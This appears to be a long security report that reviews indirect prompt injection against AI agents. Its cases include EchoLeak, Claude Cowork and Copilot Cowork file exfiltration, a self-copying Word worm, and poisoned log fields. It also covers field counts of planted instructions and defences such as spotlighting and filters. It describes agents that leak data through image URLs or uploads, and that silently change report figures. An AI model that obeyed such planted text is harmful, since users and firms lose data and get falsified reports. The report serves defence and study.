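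Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a firm's work by searching the e-mails, files and chats the user has permission to read. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single e-mail from a stranger could make Copilot leak that material. The team named the attack EchoLeak and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

The attacker sent an e-mail with an instruction planted in its text, which the recipient did not need to open. Later, the user asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot's search returned the e-mail along with internal documents. Copilot followed the instruction, picked out sensitive information from its context and put it in the address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser tried to load the image, the request sent the information to the attacker.

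Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack because the user did not have to click on anything. But the user had to ask something that led Copilot to retrieve the e-mail, so the attacker had to guess roughly what the recipient would ask about. Chang and colleagues' experiments with a planted e-mail in the Enron archive suggest that having to guess is a real obstacle for careless attackers, but only a small one if they tune their text.

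Copilot already had a filter for planted instructions, removed links to outside sites, and restricted where the images in its answers could come from, but Aim Labs got past all three defences. It described the fault as an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the firm led the model to use data the sender had no right to see. Copilot was a confused deputy in the sense explained earlier.

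Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft stated that the flaw had affected no customers, but only Microsoft holds the records that could confirm this.

### A poisoned document in Google Drive

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity presented a similar attack on ChatGPT at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The attack used connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's accounts with other services, such as Google Drive.

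*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that hid about 300 words of instructions in a document that looked like a company policy on meetings. An attacker could share the document to the victim's Drive, or the victim could upload it, unaware of the instructions. In Bargury's video of the attack, the user asks ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting. ChatGPT instead searches the Drive for API keys (the passwords that programs use to log in to services) and sends them out in the address of an image. Bargury had invented the meeting notes and the keys.

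Bargury told *Wired* magazine that he had reported the attack to OpenAI earlier in the year and that the company had quickly introduced measures against this way of extracting data. The attack could extract only a little data at a time, not whole documents, but a single short API key may give access to an entire account.

Schneier concluded from the case that there are "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". His conclusion has to rest on the theory of how models process text, because a video of one product can't support a claim about every agent. One of his readers, Matthias Urlichs, replied that developers can block data theft fairly easily. Urlichs was more worried about attacks with nothing to block, such as a planted instruction against mentioning a proposal's obvious inconsistencies.

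### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work on the user's own files, as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for its customers, published an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

The user connected Cowork to a folder of property documents, uploaded a Word file posing as a skill (a file of instructions for an agent to follow when doing a particular job), and asked Cowork to analyse the folder with it. Hidden text in the Word file led Cowork to upload the largest document it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account. That document contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve anything, although a user who expanded the record of its commands could have seen the upload.

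Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The virtual machine could not reach most outside addresses, but it could reach Anthropic's own service, which accepts files for any customer's account, including the attacker's.

Johann Rehberger had reported this exfiltration route three months earlier. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the user only asks Claude to summarise a document. Anthropic at first closed Rehberger's report, but on 30 October 2025 it confirmed that such leaks were within the scope of its reporting programme and that it should not have closed the report. The route was still open when Anthropic released Cowork, so a known weakness in a chat product now also affected an agent with access to folders on the user's computer.

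Anthropic had warned users that Cowork carried unusual risks, advised them to keep sensitive files away from it and asked them to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise the signs of prompt injection. Within days, Anthropic confirmed that it would update the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). InfoQ (2026) later reported that the change routes traffic to Anthropic's service through a program that accepts only that session's credential, so an upload with an attacker's credential should fail.

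PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It also got Claude Opus 4.5, which it considers more resistant, to leak customer records by the same route. In that run, the user was building software and had uploaded a malicious technical guide. Because the scenarios differed, the runs can't be used to compare the models' resistance, but the second shows that Opus 4.5 was also vulnerable.

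### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that acts with the user's permissions across Microsoft 365, so it can read essentially any file the user can. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how a skill file could make the agent leak some of those files.

The user uploaded the skill and asked for a review of the week's work. Copilot Cowork gathered links to recent documents, which anyone with the link could download without logging in, and then sent the user a Teams message. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded images from an outside site, and those requests passed the links to the attacker.

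According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before it sends an e-mail or a Teams message. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. Opening one such message caused a leak, though Microsoft presumably made the exception because a message to oneself seems harmless. The user also had little chance of noticing the leak, because Copilot Cowork's record of the agent's actions never displayed the contents of the message. The record in Claude Cowork did include the upload.

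The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but with so few trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 48 to 100 per cent. All five trials placed the injection in a skill, which favoured the attacker because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. PromptArmor maintains that an ordinary document or web page could also carry the injection, but these trials did not test that, and an injection in a file such as a supplier's invoice might succeed less often.

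By default, the product switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 alone, the same planted text caused more files to leak, because the model searched more thoroughly for the week's documents. An agent that is better at finding what the user wants may also find more for an attacker once it follows the attacker's instructions.

PromptArmor adds that users are likely to turn a weekly review into a scheduled task. The agent would then repeat the leak with nobody watching.

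PromptArmor published the attack as a design risk in the product and reported no fix from Microsoft. It had separately told Microsoft about a flaw that let data leave the agent's isolated environment directly. It advised administrators to cut back users' permissions and, where necessary, to block downloads from the firm's document store. Blocking downloads also stops people from opening those files in the desktop versions of Word and Excel, so few firms are likely to block them for every file.

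### From Morris II to the Word worm

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi made a text-based worm called Morris II, named after one that spread through the early internet in 1988. Their abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, describes "adversarial self-replicating prompts". A model that reads such a prompt includes a copy in its output, which passes the prompt to the next model that reads it. They demonstrated the spread between their own test e-mail assistants, which had no customers.

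Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, has since made text spread in this way through Microsoft's Copilot. Part 1 of his three-part series *Context Collapse* covered poisoning Copilot's memory, and Part 2 covered e-mails that Copilot treats as instructions. In both, outside text influenced Copilot's answers, and in some cases this could have exposed confidential information. Both attacks had stopped working by the time he published them, but the attack on Copilot for Word still worked when Måløy (2026) disclosed it in *Context Collapse, Part 3* on 28 July.

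In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee asks Copilot to draft a financial report and attaches the analysis as a source. Hidden instructions in the analysis cause Copilot to change figures in the draft and to copy the instructions into it. The employee then saves and shares the report. When a colleague uses it as a source for another report, the same thing happens without the attacker's original file.

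TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026) adds that, in the demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report, added the instructions in white text and mentioned neither change to the user. The white text was invisible on the page, but the model could still read it because Copilot for Word removes formatting before passing a document to the model. The attack could start when a user attached the file, or when Copilot found it while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, for relevant material.

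Måløy first gave Microsoft 90 days and then extended the period twice, to 144 days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and begins work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases its first mitigation, a new "Edit with Copilot" feature |
| 9 April | Måløy finds his original wording blocked, but succeeds with a new task, altering financial figures |
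| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
| 8 June | Måløy moves publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft releases its second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6, and offers Microsoft two more weeks |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

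Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher" and that it relies on safeguards at several points. Måløy wrote that no robust mitigation existed. The two statements can partly be reconciled. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), Måløy accepts that each fix blocked the specific text he had reported and that he had to alter it afterwards. But his report to Microsoft had also described the general weakness, in which a source document can steer Copilot and get it to copy text into the next document, and he could still exploit that with every mitigation in place. The general weakness matters more to a firm that uses Copilot because an attacker has no reason to use Måløy's wording.

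Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix for the general weakness since then. Willison (2026) wrote about the case in *AI Worming through Word* and was not surprised that no mitigation covered the full class of attack. He had often seen hidden white text before, including in job applications, but none designed to copy itself.

Måløy published before a fix because the agreed period had ended and because firms cannot guard against a risk they do not know about. He described the mechanism but withheld the exact text. Publishing still carried a risk, since a capable attacker might work out a substitute, but Microsoft had already tried twice to fix the flaw.

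Måløy advises customers to distrust documents from outside, review attachments before giving them to Copilot and check the result before sharing it. But an ordinary review would not reveal white text, and checking the result works only if somebody compares the figures with the originals, which removes part of the reason for using Copilot. He also suggests that generated documents carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. This would help a firm trace an infection but not prevent one.

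How far such a worm would spread depends on how often colleagues reuse infected reports and how often the instructions copy themselves into the new drafts. Suppose colleagues use each infected report as a source for two later Copilot drafts on average, and the instructions copy themselves into 60 per cent of those drafts. Each infected report then produces 1.2 new ones on average, and the number tends to grow. If colleagues reuse each report only once on average, it produces 0.6 new ones and the worm dies out. Måløy's demonstration shows that the copying can happen, but neither rate is known for any real firm.

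Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, points out that Copilot has 30 million paid seats, though most of those users may never give it an infected file. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) notes that there is no public evidence of an attack on a real organisation and that nobody has shown the instructions taking effect when a person merely opens or shares the file. The worm needs Copilot to use the file as a source.

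### Gemini Cloud Assist

The products above read documents or mail, but Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for people who run systems on Google's cloud, can read and explain log entries. Liv Matan of the security company Tenable found that outsiders could influence these explanations just by sending a web request to a customer's public service, because the service's log recorded a field that the sender had filled in.

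*Read Between The Logs* (Matan, 2025) describes a case in which the user pressed a button to have a log entry explained, without typing a question. Google's software then sent Gemini a ready-made request containing an outsider's text. Gemini could treat that text as an instruction and, for example, give an explanation with a link to the attacker's site, which an administrator would have had little reason to distrust.

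Google fixed the flaw after Tenable reported it. According to The Hacker News, Google stopped displaying clickable links in its log summaries and added other protections against injection. The log presumably still records what outsiders send, as it should.

### The SpiderLabs tests

SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, tested similar attacks in 2025 on chatbots that summarise logs for security staff. The three scenarios in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* used a web server's log, a record of failed remote logins and a record of failed Windows logins. In each, the attacker typed an instruction into a field that the system would record, without needing a valid account.

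In all three scenarios, the summary gave a false address for the attacker's computer. In the Windows scenario, it also named a payroll computer as the source of the failed logins. The chatbot then recommended that staff investigate the false address. An analyst who followed this advice would investigate the wrong computer instead of the attacker's.

LevelBlue's examples are weaker evidence about products than the other cases, because it did not name the models and wrote the chatbot's short instructions itself. It published four responses, two of them for the web server, and did not report how many attempts failed. Blunt commands seldom distorted summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, so LevelBlue's four successes may depend heavily on its choice of models and wording.

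LevelBlue held back the Windows scenario until 2026 while it dealt with the vendor, named in its *Scenario 3* as Microsoft. The complaint was about Windows itself, not an AI product. The tester had expected a 20-character limit on user names, based on documentation, but Windows recorded far longer ones, which left plenty of room for a planted instruction. Microsoft's security team decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing, and LevelBlue reports no later change.

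There is a case for Microsoft's decision, because a security log ought to record what somebody typed at a login prompt, and a shorter limit would still leave room for short instructions. The developer of the assistant that reads the log is better placed to deal with the problem, but may not know, as Microsoft does, which of the many fields in a Windows log an outsider can fill.

### OpenClaw's log headers

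OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Huang and colleagues tested for stored instructions, was also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection through its own logs. According to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*, anyone who could reach the program over the network could add text to its log by starting a connection and breaking it off. OpenClaw then logged two fields supplied by the caller without sanitising them or limiting their length.

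For harm to occur, the user also had to ask the agent to read those logs, for instance to find out why something had failed, and the agent had to be influenced by what it read. PointGuard AI has a heading about how "the breach" happened, but the text describes only a possible entry point for an attack, not a breach or a completed attack.

The developers cleaned and shortened the fields in version 2026.2.13, released in February 2026. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so people with older versions remain exposed until they install the update. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, by contrast, could change their services for every customer at once.

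### How well the fixes lasted

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI responded to the leaks mainly by blocking a route by which data could leave. Such a fix does not depend on the model recognising an attack. If the virtual machine cannot upload files to a stranger's account, planted text cannot make it do so, however persuasive the text is. Anthropic says that any defence based on probability will miss some attacks, and it has put most of its effort into limiting what its agents can do. It admits that many of its most surprising failures have also involved those limits.

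Leaks are difficult to prevent because data can leave an agent by many routes. Rehberger reported a leak through images in Bing Chat in 2023. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* recalls that Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it and that the makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed soon after. Images nevertheless carried the data in EchoLeak and the ChatGPT connectors attack in 2025, and in Copilot Cowork in 2026. In Copilot Cowork, the images loaded in Teams, so restricting what the agent's own window could load would not have helped. In Claude Cowork, the data left through an address that Anthropic had approved. InfoQ concludes that approving an address also approves everything a program can do through it.

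Willison (2026), commenting on *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, calls preventing data theft the biggest challenge in designing agents. Blocking every route by which data can leave would remove one part of his "lethal trifecta", but it would not prevent the Word attack, which put a wrong figure in a report, or a log summary that identifies the wrong computer as responsible. Urlichs's objection to Schneier applies to both cases.

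In the Word case, a fix aimed at wording lasted at most six days. Microsoft released its new editing feature on 3 April, and on 9 April Måløy confirmed that his old text failed, then succeeded with a new one. Vendors can also reword their own instructions to the model. Google, for example, has described surrounding the user's request with reminders to ignore instructions in the content. None of these cases tests such reminders alone. Måløy's general objection that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection" would apply to them, since the model reads the reminder and the planted text together.

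The change of model was meant to close the vulnerability, but the fix lasted only one day. The upgrade may still have made the attack less reliable, since Måløy needed only one success on 15 July. If GPT-5.5 had cut the success rate from 90 per cent to 5, for example, a persistent researcher could still have got through, while an attacker with one chance would usually have failed. Nobody has published success rates from before and after the upgrade, so it is impossible to tell whether they fell. The success on GPT-5.6 suggests that customers should not expect the next model to solve the problem.

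Requiring human approval might have stopped the leak from Copilot Cowork if Microsoft had applied the requirement to messages that users receive from their own agent. The approval screen would have had to show the whole message, including its image URLs. A busy user might still have approved a routine weekly summary without reading the URLs.

Cleaning the fields of a log can remove planted text before a model reads it. OpenClaw's developers could easily shorten the fields, because nobody needs thousands of characters from a failed connection to find a fault. A shortened field can still hold a short instruction, but Pasquini and colleagues' neutral labels would remove it. Documents are harder to clean. Word's developers could strip out white text, but Copilot has to read the visible sentences of a market analysis to draft a report from it, and an attacker can put instructions in those too.

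## Field observations: planted instructions found in real files and mail

Researchers carried out the attacks on Copilot, Claude and the other products, and disclosed that they had done so. Other people have planted instructions in files and e-mails meant for real readers, and security companies, journalists and academics have found some of them. Finding one in an invoice shows that somebody put it there, but not that an agent read the invoice or that the firm lost anything as a result. Most published findings report only that an instruction was present.

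### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints by authors from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Murray later tested PhantomLint on 113 real documents, but he had found them by searching for typical phrases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all preprints contain such text. Neither count is evidence that a reviewer gave one of these papers to a model. The controlled peer-review experiments make it plausible that some scores would have risen if reviewers had done so, but connecting an instruction to a real acceptance would require seeing the reviews and knowing which reviewers had used a model.

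Conference organisers have since planted instructions of their own. ICML 2026 had one reviewer policy that banned language models and another that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers hid text in the PDF of every submission, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by coincidence. A person checked every match.

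*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers found 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model but had used one in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each paper's share of the reviewing had broken the rule. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

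This field evidence is unusually complete because the organisers knew the instruction was in every file, its effect appeared in the finished reviews, and the consequences for the reviewers are on record. Although the organisers were enforcing a rule rather than committing fraud, they used the same mechanism as an indirect injection. The instruction was only to add two phrases to a review, and a model that complies with it might still refuse to forward a mailbox.

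Nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the 795 reviews, because the number of reviewers who broke the rule undetected is unknown. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. If the rate was 80 per cent during the review period and reviewers pasted in the output unchanged, about 1,000 reviews broke the rule. The true figure could be much higher, since reviewers could remove the hidden text or edit the phrases out, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method may have caught only the most careless violations.

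NeurIPS 2026 hid similar instructions in its papers, and some reviewers noticed. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw some of the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word files. He first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found one prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper.

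Anyone who counts hidden instructions could make Auer's mistake, because a scanner that finds one in a conference PDF can't show whether the author or the organiser put it there. The NeurIPS committee has been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers, but Auer suspects that other reviewers have rejected papers for the same reason he did.

### Planted text in mail and logs

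Much of the planted text that security companies find in e-mail is meant for the security software that inspects it, not for the recipient's assistant. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reports that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing was an attempt to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. Sublime calls these attacks "indirect" and uses "direct" for mail that tries to make an agent take an action. This report calls both indirect.

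SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden text instructing a language model to classify the message as benign. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes phishing emails padded with hidden passages about innocent subjects, including a love story, apparently to make the whole message look harmless. Vendors often count such passages as prompt injection, although they contain misleading data and no instructions.

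An interviewee in the same article, Wescott, had seen "a few dozen" cases in one week but added, "We did not see it work." Sublime Security's published examples also show failed attacks. In *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media*, the company's software flagged a message with hidden text as malicious because of other signs, such as brand impersonation and suspicious links. A security system examined the planted text, and the attack failed. The example doesn't show how other companies' filters performed, and a vendor has little reason to publish the messages its own product missed.

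The sender's intent can also be hard to establish. A researcher quoted in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* found text in a phishing e-mail that closely resembled instructions to a model, but said it might have been meaningless filler or a false trail.

In October 2026 two vendors described mail aimed at recipients' AI assistants. Barracuda, which sells e-mail security, published its findings on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body. Besides this ordinary phishing lure for the human reader, the e-mail contained a planted instruction that could lead an assistant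 to summarise the message as legitimate or urgent.

Barracuda also gives the example of an invoice e-mail, very similar to the clerk's, with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a false priority item about changing a supplier's payment details. Another example is a résumé containing a hidden request for a score of 10 out of 10.

Barracuda presented these as real examples, so they are evidence that attackers have planted such instructions. The account describes what the instructions could make an assistant do, but includes no case in which an assistant did it. Mascellino also notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

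*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice-fraud campaign that Sublime saw on 22 October. The messages contained a hidden instruction aimed at agents that summarise mail or act on it. They impersonated a North American cybersecurity company, demanded about $88,000, and usually went to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target firm, invented earlier replies so the request looked like part of a conversation, and offered a 10 per cent discount that was about to expire.

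The messages already contained a complete fraud aimed at people, so adding the hidden instruction took the attackers almost no extra effort. They could have included it without knowing whether any targets used an agent. The campaign therefore shows that criminals consider the technique worth trying, which is much weaker evidence than a case in which an agent caused a payment.

Both companies had products to sell. ITWeb's *Barracuda launches integrated e-mail protection for AI-era protection* (2026), a distributor's announcement, appeared six days before Barracuda's findings. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists a product announcement on 21 October, the day before the company saw the campaign, and an article about the campaign on 26 October. This commercial interest is no reason to think the vendors invented the messages, and few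 other organisations can examine so much private mail. But the vendors chose which messages to publicise, and striking examples are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

According to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, Sublime put hidden-text attacks at less than 1 per cent of the traffic it saw. This is only an upper limit, so a firm receiving 10,000 messages a day could face 90 attacks a day or one a month.

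Proofpoint, another e-mail security company, did not establish in its August 2026 report that such attacks were widespread. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, written the same month, Underhill (2026) described criminals developing tools for these attacks but cautioned that an agent can encounter malicious content without the attack succeeding. In May, Addison (2026) acknowledged only a handful of attested victims in *How email-delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI*, although her employer, Darktrace, also sells defences.

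There is even less field evidence about logs. The security company Sygnia has reported log text aimed at AI analysis. If the text came from a real intrusion, it would be the closest real counterpart to the laboratory tests on logs, but without confirmation it is safer to class it with demonstrations such as LevelBlue's. In June 2025 Check Point Research described a malware sample containing text addressed to AI analysers, but the text failed against the models Check Point tried.

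### Instructions on web pages

The largest systematic count of planted instructions covers web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Nobody has published a comparable search of private mail or company archives.

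A search for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions returned 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials, program code or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, by whether the text was addressed to an automated reader. They confirmed 12,075 instances, fewer than half of the matches, on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

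To broaden their collection, the researchers added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet. They searched these services specifically for planted instructions, so the combined set of 15,387 instances shows how varied such text is but not how common. The table lists the purposes of the instructions, some of which had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
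|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting private data | 13 | 10 |

Like the ICML organisers, who were enforcing their own rule, many site owners were protecting their own material from AI programs that collect it. Site operators wrote about 81 per cent of the Common Crawl instances. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, wrote most of the rest, and visitors' comments accounted for under 2 per cent. Only 48 instances in the whole collection promoted a job candidate. Attempts to steal data, the main concern in the product disclosures, were very rare, although 157 instances were attempts to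 get the reader to run commands.

Only 54 templates covered 95 per cent of the texts. A filter that recognised those templates would do well on this collection, but the researchers found the texts by searching for known phrases, so the collection favours familiar wording. They describe their count as a lower bound because it misses disguised instructions, images and most text in other languages.

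Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained a planted instruction at that time. This figure overstates how long a typical instruction lasts, because the researchers started with pages that still had one in October 2025. They missed instructions that had been added and removed before then.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, which summarised each page in four formats. In 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6 per cent), the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page. The rate was highest for pages reduced to plain text, at 3.9 per cent overall and 8.0 per cent for small models. Plain text lacks the formatting that might show a model that an instruction was hidden, and text extraction often removes such formatting from uploaded files.

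Results for fuller formats look better than they should because they include runs that failed to produce a summary, which aren't evidence of resistance. When the models received a page's HTML code, they followed the instruction in 1.1 per cent of runs, but 20.3 per cent ended in an error because the page was too long.

The low success rates are consistent with the instructions used. Nearly all were blunt commands to abandon the current task, and such commands also did badly in several of the log experiments. The laboratory attacks that succeeded much more often used text that researchers had written or tuned for a particular agent. These runs show how models respond to planted text that exists on the web, but they are still laboratory tests. They don't show that a working agent visited any of the pages, and the models had no tools that could do harm.

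Web pages are only a proxy for files, so the figure of eight pages per million is no basis for estimating how many invoices contain an instruction. A site owner writes for every visitor, and much of the text in this collection is mainly useful against programs that gather pages in bulk. Someone who sends a false invoice chooses the recipient and can guess what the recipient's agent will be asked to do. In addition, about half of the instances were in HTTP headers, which are technical fields that a web server sends with a page and have no close equivalent in a PDF.

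### The claim that 11 per cent of agents survive

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a survey led by the security company Adversa AI, scored 100 agents on published evidence, without giving any of them a document. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* states that the survey is "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit". Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) nevertheless drew on it for the headline claim that only 11 per cent of agents survive "a single hostile document".

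Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes two scores for each agent. The attack-surface score runs from 1 to 10 and measures how exposed the agent is, based on features such as memory, tools and outside content. The defence score runs from 0 to 15, with up to three points each for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring. Both scores are based on vendors' documents, published vulnerabilities and other people's research, and apply to each product's default settings. A defence that only the vendor has documented can earn at most two of its three points.

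An agent belongs to the 11 per cent if its attack-surface score is at least 5 and its defence score is at least 7. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) places another 33 per cent in a group with equally strong defences and less exposure, so 44 per cent of the agents were well defended by the survey's own measure. In the headline figure, the 33 per cent count as failures because they are less exposed to attack.

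The scoring rules make that reading even stranger, because a published attack raises an agent's attack-surface score. If an agent had an attack-surface score of 4.9, a published attack could move it into the supposedly surviving 11 per cent, provided its defence score stayed at 7 or more.

Adversa AI's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Security Risks* explains Bedrock's place in the survey. Bedrock scored 4.92 for attack surface, partly because Unit 42 had demonstrated planted text in its memory, and 4 for defence. It received no points for input or output filters because customers have to switch Amazon's on, so a customer who had done so would have a better-defended agent than the one in the survey. The profile reasonably summarises what was known about the default product but contains no new test.

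Neelou and colleagues found Willison's "lethal trifecta" in nearly all the agents and inferred that one hostile document could compromise almost any of them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) says more cautiously that nearly all the agents meet the conditions for such a takeover. Those conditions make serious harm possible, but the chance that a particular file succeeds also depends on the model and the attacker's text.

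Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) calls the survey independent. People from several other organisations contributed, and the scoring method is public, so readers can check the arithmetic. But Adversa AI works in the market that the survey describes as badly defended. The survey's most useful finding for a buyer may be that public evidence supports only 17 per cent of the defence points it awarded.

### Attacks that leave no record

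Commercial interest probably makes planted instructions look more dangerous than the known cases justify, but other gaps in the evidence make them look less dangerous. A security company counts only the messages it catches. If planted text causes a filter to classify an e-mail as harmless, the company doesn't count it, so the figures are likely to leave out the most effective attacks.

Firms also have good reasons not to let outsiders search their contracts, mail and logs. They may not search these records themselves, and a firm that finds an attack may prefer not to disclose it. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat an agent with no known attacks as unexamined, and the same caution applies to a company archive that nobody has searched.

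Even a firm that notices a loss may blame the wrong cause. Suppose a financial controller pays one of the $88,000 invoices after reading an assistant's summary that called it urgent. The firm would find a forged invoice, a false discount and an employee who believed them, and would probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. The e-mail alone would not show whether the hidden instruction had affected the controller's decision.

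The ICML organisers could connect a file to its effect because they gave each paper its own pair of phrases and then looked for that pair in the reviews. A criminal's invoice won't contain such a marker, so to investigate the payment, the firm would need to have kept the summary the controller saw and a record of which messages the assistant read before writing it.

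## Tests of trained resistance, filters and restricted permissions

Most evidence about defences comes from researchers who attack an agent with a defence switched on and compare the result with the defence off, because a firm that can't tell whether a planted instruction caused a loss also can't tell whether a defence prevented one. Training changes the model, and marking changes how outside text appears in the context. A filter checks the text before the model acts on it, and restricted permissions limit what the agent can do once it follows a planted instruction.

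### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described a method that ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if conflicting instructions had not been there. They treated every instruction in a tool result as a conflict. This simplifies training, but an agent that followed it strictly would ignore a supplier's harmless request to quote a reference number.

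Training a model to resist injection covers both visible and hidden instructions, but a firm that rents a model has to rely on the developer to do it. This training is separate from training a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests least often of the models compared.

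### Marking untrusted text

The program that assembles the model's context can usually identify which text came from a file, so it can mark that text for the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft called this "spotlighting" and tried three versions: putting delimiters around the text, inserting a special character between its words, and encoding all of it. The developer then explains the mark in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything that carries it. In their tests, marking cut the attack success rate from more than 50 per cent to below 2 per cent.

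Delimiters mark only the start and end of a passage, while a character inserted between the words marks it throughout. Encoding makes the passage look least like an instruction, but weaker models make mistakes when decoding it, which makes their summaries worse. All three methods work only if the model treats the marked text as data. The mark is also lost when the agent rewrites the invoice as a note, unless the developer has set up the agent to mark the note too.

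### Filtering the text

A general-purpose filter is usually a small model that scores how closely a passage resembles a planted instruction. The surrounding program blocks or removes anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless documents, such as ordinary invoices. Performance depends heavily on the type of content that carries the instruction. The filters tested on LogJack missed nearly all of its planted log entries, and the PDF detectors struggled with unfamiliar hiding methods.

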